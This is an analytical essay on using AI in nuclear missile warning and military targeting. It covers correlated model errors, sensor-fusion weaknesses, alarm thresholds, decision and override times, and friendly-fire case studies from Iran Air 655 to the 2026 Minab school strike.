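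Language models, which officers may use to condense reports, provide less independent confirmation because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. A rival company's model is therefore a weak second opinion, and another copy of the same model adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors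 of copies of one model. At that level, ten copies are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different sets of data. This could help if the data come from different sources. Retraining on the same data would do little, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) concludes that reducing shared errors in that case requires additional data.

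A single model that fuses both feeds removes the separate radar result that officers could have compared with the satellite's. Recent tests of software for self-driving cars show that the second sensor may then contribute little. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine a camera with radar. They blurred the images, as dirt or vibration might, and left the radar data unchanged. In the two programs that detect objects, mild motion blur cut the detection score by 14 and 20 per cent, and strong blur cut it by 25 per cent in both. In a program that estimates distance, mild blur made the average error three and a half times as large.

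The programs relied mainly on the camera, so the undamaged radar did not prevent these losses. When the researchers deleted 70 per cent of the radar points instead, the detection scores fell by less than 3 per cent. Such programs commonly pick out objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar readings that match one, which discards radar evidence of anything the camera has missed. The percentages do not apply to missile warning, where the sensors and targets are different. But a warning system with the same design could display a threat as confirmed by two sensors when the detection depended almost entirely on one of them.

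### Why a crisis lowers the threshold

The engineers Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the best threshold in 1954. Counting only the costs of errors, their rule is to sound the alarm when

*likelihood ratio of the evidence > odds against an attack × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

Here each sensor reading has its own likelihood ratio, which is higher for stronger readings. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In peacetime the odds against an attack are about a million to one, so a reading needs a ratio of about 1,000 to justify an alarm. In a crisis the odds are 999 to one, so a ratio of about 1 is enough, and readings that fit a harmless event as well as they fit an attack set off the alarm.

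How much a lower threshold increases false alarms depends on how much the satellite's readings during an attack overlap with its readings when there is none. If the two sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to fit the earlier example, the lower threshold raises the hit rate from 92 to 99.7 per cent and multiplies the false-alarm rate by 100. An alarm during the crisis would then be right about 23 per cent of the time. With the peacetime threshold, it would be right about 96 per cent of the time, but the detector would miss 8 per cent of attacks.

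That is worthwhile given the assumed harm from each kind of error. Those assumptions suit the "assured" warning of short-range missiles that Hayes describes, but not an alarm that might set off a counter-strike. A false alarm is also more likely to start a war when tension is high, so the same formula may call for a stricter threshold in a crisis. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set several thresholds for a graded series of actions. A warning centre could use a low threshold for checking other sensors and a very high one for anything the other side might mistake for an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the warnings before Pearl Harbor and includes the option of waiting for more signals, which reduces lead time.

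Data cannot settle how to weigh misses against false alarms. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off a subjective value judgment. Engineers make that judgment, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how heavily to penalise a classifier for misses during training.

In a Cold War crisis, NORAD needed less evidence from its sensors to conclude that an attack was under way. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. International tension could count as one of the two, so a single false alarm was enough to complete the pair. In the illustrative example, the probability of an attack is only 50% given both a crisis and a satellite alarm. NORAD also worried that saboteurs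 might disable a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built this practice into a model of American and Russian false alarms, assuming that two kinds of sensor must agree in calm times and that one is enough in a crisis. With their inputs, crises take up less than 1 per cent of the time but account for roughly half the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent for the annual risk. The large share for crises also partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about them.

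### Scarce examples and deliberate deception

Machine learning brings further difficulties, starting with its training examples. Space Force crews track thousands of potential missile incidents each month, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET, so a program can learn what a missile plume looks like, but no one has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers can simulate one, but only with the weapons, tactics and weather they think to include. Swets and colleagues warned in 2000 that statistical rules become less accurate on cases that differ substantially from the original sample, and a surprise attack is likely to be such a case.

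Confidence scores can hide this weakness. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) lists a confidence rating among the requirements for missile-warning AI. A score is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real, and likewise for other scores. Because attacks are so rare, developers may train a classifier on a set in which half the examples are attacks. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that set, a score of 99.9 per cent means the evidence is 999 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a false alarm (a likelihood ratio of 999). If only one event in a million is an attack in actual use, an alert with that score has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Engineers can correct the score if they know the base rate, but they have to guess it, and it changes with every crisis.

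An adversary can also look for conditions that make the detector fail and create them on purpose. In one test, Zhou and colleagues simulated placing an extra lens in front of the camera. At the strongest setting, the lens cut object-detection scores by about a quarter, and an attacker would not have needed to know how the software worked. On a border, an adversary could use decoys, jamming or fabricated images.

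An attacker may want to cause false alarms or missed attacks. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an enemy could cause false alarms until operators hesitate to declare a real emergency, or could persuade them that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. The low combined error rate found by multiplying two sensors' error rates offers no protection here, because an enemy who understands both sensors can try to deceive them at once.

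### AI that recognises false alarms

Training data on harmless events are plentiful. Satellites have recorded years of sunlight, fires and sensor noise, and a program can learn to recognise them. Northrop Grumman's software for classifying tracks removes 80 per cent of the false ones, according to Reim. With 1,200 false alarms for each launch, that would leave 240. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so a filter like this may be needed just to keep the number from growing. The software passes doubtful tracks to an operator instead of deleting them, and its developers aim to lose no real missile.

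Such a filter would help most in a crisis. If AI cut the illustrative satellite's false-alarm rate by 80 per cent and left its hit rate unchanged, a peacetime alarm would still be right only 0.5 per cent of the time. In the crisis, the share of correct alarms would rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

AI could also reduce misses. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that more accurate warning would mean fewer false alarms and fewer undetected attacks. Both can fall because a program that weighs many features together can separate plumes from similarly bright clouds. The scores for plumes and clouds then overlap less, which raises the whole ROC curve. A government could use this gain to reduce both errors, or use all of it to detect fainter objects and have as many false alarms as before.

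Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present it to leaders who fear an attack. He would train it on past false alarms so that it could offer the kind of alternative explanation Petrov had to find himself. This would be valuable when officers are inclined to expect the worst. But it would give an attacker a reason to imitate a familiar false alarm, and it might not help with a new kind of harmless event, such as the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm.

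Accuracy alone would not show that such an algorithm works. In the peacetime example, a program that labelled every event a false alarm would be right on 999,999 events in a million and would miss every attack. A convincing test would compare the ROC curves of the old and new systems on the same recorded events. The testers would keep whole categories of event out of the training data, such as all sunlit clouds or all missiles of one type, to see how the software handles unfamiliar events. They would also degrade one sensor at a time, have a hostile team design decoys, and measure how often the sensors are wrong at the same time.

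The number of trials limits what any test can establish. If a detector makes no errors in independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence. With a few thousand tracks a month, crews could confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent in a month or two, but confirming a rate below one in a million would take decades. Confirming a hit rate of at least 99 per cent would take about 300 attacks without a miss, which testers would have to simulate.

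## Does AI give leaders more time to decide, or less?

Officers can check a doubtful alarm only if they have time to do it. How much time leaders have depends on how soon the missile will arrive and how much of that period the warning chain uses up:

*decision time = warning time − detection − classification and relay − convening leaders − carrying out the order*

Warning time here means the time from launch to impact. Under launch on warning, some of that time must be left for crews to act before the missile lands. A government willing to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards does not face this deadline.

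Suppose, for illustration, that a missile takes eight minutes to arrive and the four steps take 90, 120, 120 and 90 seconds. That leaves leaders 60 seconds to decide. If AI cuts a total of 100 seconds from classification and relay, they have 160. If the rival then builds a faster missile, or the government adopts a doctrine of responding earlier, and this shortens the available time by 120 seconds, leaders have 40 seconds, 20 fewer than before they adopted AI.

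| Seconds (illustrative) | No AI | AI | AI, 120 seconds lost | No AI, 120 seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 480 | 480 | 360 | 360 |
| Detection | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Classification and relay | 120 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Convening leaders | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Carrying out the order | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Left to decide | 60 | 160 | 40 | −60 |

Decision time is the time left after the other steps, so small changes in the length of those steps have a large effect on it. In this example, AI shortens the four steps by about a quarter in total, which nearly triples the time to decide.

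Whether AI gave leaders more time depends on why the 120 seconds disappeared. If the rival would have built the faster missile anyway, the right comparison is with the last column, where even an instant decision would come a minute too late. By that comparison, AI has given leaders 100 more seconds. If the rival built the missile in response to the AI, or generals changed the doctrine because the AI made an earlier response possible, then AI has left leaders with 20 seconds less.

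### The case that AI buys time

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because it can recognise patterns faster and analyse more of the data than a person can. She expects this to greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it works, but she also warns of false alarms. Leaders with 160 seconds are also more likely to have time to wait for a second sensor than leaders with 60.

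AI can save more time before anyone has launched anything. In HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*, the head of the US Air Force's special operations command said that AI had let analysts circulate processed intelligence in seconds, when the normal process could take hours. Sensor fusion also saves time because officers no longer have to compare several screens. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that one program has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. If a border command learns in the morning instead of the evening that tanks have left their barracks, it has the whole day to find out why.

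AI would probably save less time in missile warning than these examples suggest. Software already builds the tracks and triggers the alert, so officers' checks of the data take up much of the time for classification and relay. If AI saved most of that time, it would do so partly by replacing those checks, and leaders would get the warning sooner but with fewer people having examined it.

### The case that AI takes time away

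In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the expected gain in time an illusion, because people must spend extra time verifying what the AI reports. An officer cannot tell from good test results whether the alert on the screen is one of the rare errors. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not, and officers may be unable to trace why it raised the alert. In the worked example, 100 seconds of extra verification would cancel the whole gain.

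But officers had to check alerts from older systems too, and a second sensor can do part of the checking while leaders are still joining the call. The objection therefore applies mainly to AI whose errors are harder to recognise than those of the system it replaces.

Superiors may also use the time AI saves to demand faster work. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as when a missile is in flight, from induced scarcity, as when commanders expect staff to keep pace with a machine. As an example of induced scarcity, they give Israel's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. Unnamed sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by how many they produced, and that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military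 disputes parts of this reporting. If it is accurate, the reviewers were short of time because of a policy, and a warning centre could create the same shortage by requiring crews to report an attack as soon as the software can.

Rivals can use AI as well. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helps American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). An attacker that achieves this leaves the defender less time to decide. If both sides try to do it, each may lose the seconds its own software gains because the other side is also moving faster, and the pressure to strike first may grow.

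### When warning outruns understanding

Leaders may have days to decide how to respond to troop movements, but a fast warning can still cause trouble. In the June 2026 RSIS commentary, Dennis Phua argues that a warning can arrive before leaders understand what is happening. AI can flag an unusual movement and generate possible responses in seconds. Leaders still have to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and judge how the other side will see their actions, all of which is much harder to speed up.

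Phua mainly argues that leaders often need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. A president who cannot tell whether an exercise is a bluff may sensibly decide that doing nothing is riskier than a limited precaution, and order a higher alert, more reconnaissance flights or talks with allies. But the other side can mistake extra reconnaissance for a search for targets, or think that a deployment meant to keep options open is preparation for an attack. Talks that reassure an ally may convince the opponent that a coalition is forming. When the opponent reacts, leaders must interpret a situation that their own precautions have changed. This can happen even if every sensor is right and everyone behaves rationally.

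Phua says that faster warning may compress the time for interpretation, but it does so only if leaders act sooner. Suppose ships begin to gather off a coast, leaders hear about them after 12 hours, and analysts need until the 48th hour to work out their purpose. Leaders then spend 36 hours knowing about the ships without knowing why they are there. If AI reports the ships within minutes and the analysts still finish at the 48th hour, that period grows to almost 48 hours. Leaders lose nothing by this and could use the extra half-day to ask questions, but in that time they could also do something that the other side misreads.

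The argument therefore depends on whether leaders can bear to wait, and Phua offers no data on that. He discusses the 1983 and 1995 false alarms but acknowledges that they do not show AI will produce similar crises. The 1979 NORAD alarm fits his argument better, because aircraft took off before officers had identified the error.

Phua agrees that warning can strengthen deterrence, and he does not want to slow it. He also accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. He proposes that leaders ask four questions before they respond to an AI-enabled warning: whether others will see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows the leaders' later options.

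### Maven in the war with Iran

The clearest evidence on what militaries do with faster software comes from targeting. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons.

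*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven's managers now claim that it can handle 5,000 targets a day.

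Those figures do not show how much time AI saved, because the pace of a bombing campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners chose before the war. Cooper said that AI tools reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, but did not name the tools. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports a reduction from hours or days to minutes.

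Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. This is a saving in staff, and the account comes largely from people who had worked on the system. A commander could assign the freed analysts to checking, but army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

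People would have a lot to check in those 72 seconds. In the corps's 2024 tests, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say these are the latest public figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven had caught up with the analysts by the time of the war.

### Speed or old intelligence at Minab?

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

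One explanation is outdated intelligence. The site had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An American analyst noted changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled target lists before the war. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

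Others blame haste. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

AI's role is harder to establish. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review blamed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts, according to Erfan's (2026) summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call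 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. Kane and Chaudhry, writing before Bloomberg's report, saw broad failures in American targeting rather than a distinct AI error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

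Outdated intelligence and haste could both explain the mistake. The old record made the school look like a military target, and if Cohen's sources are right, commanders in a hurry dismissed the warning that could have exposed the error. The United States had chosen when to start the war, so it created much of the time pressure itself. It is less certain that AI caused the hurry, because commanders might have rushed the first day's strikes without it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

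Software can also add checks. After the strike, the military and Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the system to flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

All of this concerns targeting, where the attacker usually chooses when to strike and can postpone a doubtful strike. In missile warning, the other side sets the deadline. The war with Iran suggests that fusion software can help a military act faster and that commanders may use the time saved to carry out more strikes. It cannot show whether AI would distinguish a real attack from a false alarm, or what a president would do with another 100 seconds. Warning crews have no list of further targets, so they have less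 reason than a targeting cell to fill the time they save. The danger for them is that a new doctrine will require an earlier response.

### The steps that AI can shorten

AI can save the most time in classification and relay, and in sorting reports before a crisis. It can speed up detection by picking out fainter signals, but software can't make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. When aides convene leaders, software can open the lines and prepare a summary, but the leaders must still wake up, reach a phone and take in what they hear. AI can also write an order instantly, though crews and launchers need time to carry it out.

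The formula does not include time for consulting an ally or asking the other side, so leaders who want to do either must use some of their own decision time. In the worked example, a two-minute call to the other side's headquarters fits into 160 seconds but not into 60 or 40. AI can translate the call, but it cannot ensure that the officer at the other end picks up, knows what a distant missile unit has just done, or tells the truth about it. An ally's leaders may also need to meet before they can answer, and they may want to see the evidence themselves.

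## How quickly can a person overrule a machine warning?

Extra decision time prevents a mistake only if someone uses it to stop the response. Override latency, counted from the machine's alert, is the sum of five steps:

*override latency = noticing + understanding + checking + deciding + taking effect*

To overrule a machine warning, an officer has to notice that it may be wrong, understand what the machine has detected and what will happen next, check the warning against other evidence, decide to cancel, and get the cancellation to the crew or the launcher. Any of these steps can cause delay. Hawaii's false alert took 38 minutes to correct, and most of that time was spent on the last step.

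Noticing that an alarm is false can be the hardest step in overruling it, because a false alarm usually appears on the screen with the same symbol as a real one. Only doubt would prompt the officer to start overruling it, and a busy officer may not have any.

### Waiting for approval, or acting unless stopped

A weapon system can recommend a response and wait for a person to approve it, or it can start a countdown and carry out the response unless a person vetoes it. Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, can operate either way.

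The same delay matters far more when the system fires unless a person vetoes it than when it waits for approval. Suppose crews take a median of 40 seconds to overrule a false alarm, and one crew in five takes longer than 60. A system that fires after 60 seconds will then fire on one false alarm in five, even though every crew would have cancelled given more time. If a bad radio link adds 20 seconds to each override, the median rises to 60 and the system fires on half of the false alarms. If the system waits for approval, the extra 20 seconds cause no launches.

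Waiting for approval uses up time in a real attack, when each second brings the missile closer. If the radio fails completely, a system that needs approval from headquarters does nothing, while a system that fires unless headquarters vetoes it will fire. Engineers therefore have a reason to choose a veto for defences against missiles that arrive within seconds. That reason is much weaker for a counter-strike, which a government can often postpone.

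An approval step also protects less than it appears to if people approve out of habit. Once someone has approved a response, there is again limited time to stop it. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as AI ranks and filters more of the information and the pace increases, the person keeps formal authority but becomes a supervisor rather than a decision-maker. They offer no measurements.

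### How long do drivers and pilots need?

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and they ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

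Some people need much longer than the median time to take control back from a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator in non-emergency conditions. The median was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed ten seconds based on those medians would not have given the slowest drivers enough time.

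These figures measure how quickly a driver takes the controls, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. They placed the other cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to seven to 12 seconds, and their judgment of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

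In aviation, the international standard for collision-avoidance alerts assumes that pilots begin to respond within five seconds. Pilots train for that alert and know how to respond. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when emergencies came as they did in training, but more slowly and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly.

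The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers overestimate how quickly people will react. Software on the plane pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high, and kept doing so unless the pilots stopped it. Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020, investigators for the US House transportation committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

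A command post would probably need longer than any of these averages. A driver can check the road with a glance, while an officer may have to telephone a radar station. A driver also acts alone. If three officers must all agree, the decision has to wait for the slowest, and if each has a one-in-five chance of needing more than 60 seconds, the chance that at least one of them will is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). Relaying the decision takes further time. Duty officers are already watching the screens, which gives them an advantage over drivers who are reading, so the driving times are a likely lower bound for the whole process but not for every step.

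### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Investigations of air-defence errors give a rough idea of how people carry out these steps under fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the captain had less than five minutes to decide. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the plane was getting five or six miles closer every minute.

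The ship's Aegis system, which links radar to weapons, tracked the plane accurately. The misidentification began with transponder codes, which aircraft send in reply to radio queries. The airliner sent only the civilian code, but an operator also received a military one and reported the plane as an Iranian F-14 fighter. In *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, Cox (2018) says the military code most likely came from an F-14 on the ground at the same airport. Crowe explains how the operator could have received it. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield, and the query did not follow the plane unless someone moved it by hand.

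A sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial. The ship broadcast ten warnings on distress frequencies but none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers were using, and nobody on the plane replied.

The captain received the airliner's correct range and altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although the radar data showed it climbing. Between 20 and 30 seconds later, the captain decided to fire. Crowe could not explain the mistake. Cox's explanation is that the captain asked about the track number he had for the airliner after the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet that was descending.

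The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had seen the plane climbing steadily and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the crew of Vincennes, because he assumed that their more advanced ship had better information.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe's account differs and is more likely to be right. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. It supplied a climbing track and a civilian code, and the crew misread them.

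Crowe thought that better data would not have changed the decision because, even without the F-14 label, the plane would still have been an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying toward the ship and ignored its warnings. But Crowe was defending a captain and his own earlier statements. He had first told the public that the plane was diving outside its air corridor. Investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The captain had also taken his ship into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, which shortened the time he had to decide.

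### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly identified both aircraft as threats.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been aimed at the battery. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary (2004), the classification rules were very broad and the plane's path fit them. The battery queried the plane's identity but got no reply, probably because the plane's transponder had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They could not easily consult anyone because their communications equipment had not arrived, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats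 rather than false alarms. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) also lists the transponder, the training and the missing equipment as causes.

The British board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. The crew could have prevented the deaths without identifying it. But waiting would have meant risking a missile strike, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

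The F/A-18 case is closer to a failed veto. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew needed to understand that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire, and they apparently did not.

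In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic, that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and that operators needed more control. It also noted that some 60 Patriot units had been deployed while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur somewhere.

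### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had left Tehran minutes earlier. All 176 people aboard died. Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report (2021) that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north. The screen therefore showed the plane's direction with an error of more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from Tehran seemed to be approaching the city.

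The operator reported the target, but the message never reached the coordination centre. The general in charge of the unit said publicly that the operator had ten seconds to decide and mistook the plane for a cruise missile. The civil aviation authority's timeline shows more time, with somewhat under a minute between detection and the first launch. A second missile followed within about half a minute.

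Under the unit's rules, an operator who could not reach the centre was not allowed to fire. This was formally an approval system, so a lost connection should have meant no launch, but nothing in the equipment prevented the operator from firing. In 2021, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for leaving the airspace open and for poor control over the unit. The Iranian findings come from the state that fired, and outsiders have not been able to question the crew.

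### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

The closest thing to a published override time comes from the Red Sea. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that the supposed enemy missile had friendly tracks, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

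Even an immediate order to cease fire would probably have come too late for the first plane, but it might have stopped the second missile. The crew also targeted a third jet but never fired at it. They might not have heard such an order, however. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed. Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information he had.

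Much less is known about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and early speculation centred on a Patriot battery. Press reports soon pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 instead. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account based on three people familiar with the first reports, and EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) adds an American official's statement that one pilot fired three missiles. In June, Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) gave the same explanation.

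Nobody has explained the mistake. Unverified video suggests that the pilot fired from within sight of the American planes, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that ground controllers might have directed the pilot to the wrong target, but thought even that was barely plausible. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the incident as friendly fire but gives no cause. In December, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still called it an apparent case of friendly fire. There is no official timeline and no evidence that AI was involved. So far, there is also neither for an American F-16 that another US aircraft brought down on 4 December 2026, according to preliminary findings in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter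 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### When would a faster veto have helped?

| Case | Time available | What the machine showed | What the crew did | Would a faster veto have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Under 5 minutes, 20–30 seconds after the altitude error | A climbing plane with a civilian code, plus a stray military code | Believed it was a descending F-14 | No, unless someone corrected that belief |
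| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the label and fired | No, but waiting probably would |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | A ballistic missile | Readied launchers in automatic mode | Yes, if the crew had expected a launch |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 10 seconds to just under a minute | A plane heading the wrong way | Fired without approval | Perhaps for the second missile |
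| F/A-18s, 2024 | About 1 minute for both launches | Friendly jets without a working identification | Took them for enemy missiles | Perhaps for the second missile |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Pilot reportedly fired three missiles | Unknown |

How fast people can act on an alert is a separate problem from why they follow one and reject another. A quicker cancel button would not have saved the Iranian airliner, because the ship's captain did not want to cancel. He needed the correct altitude, and Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt a label that looked accurate. An AI tool that made a machine's output more persuasive might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Tornado.

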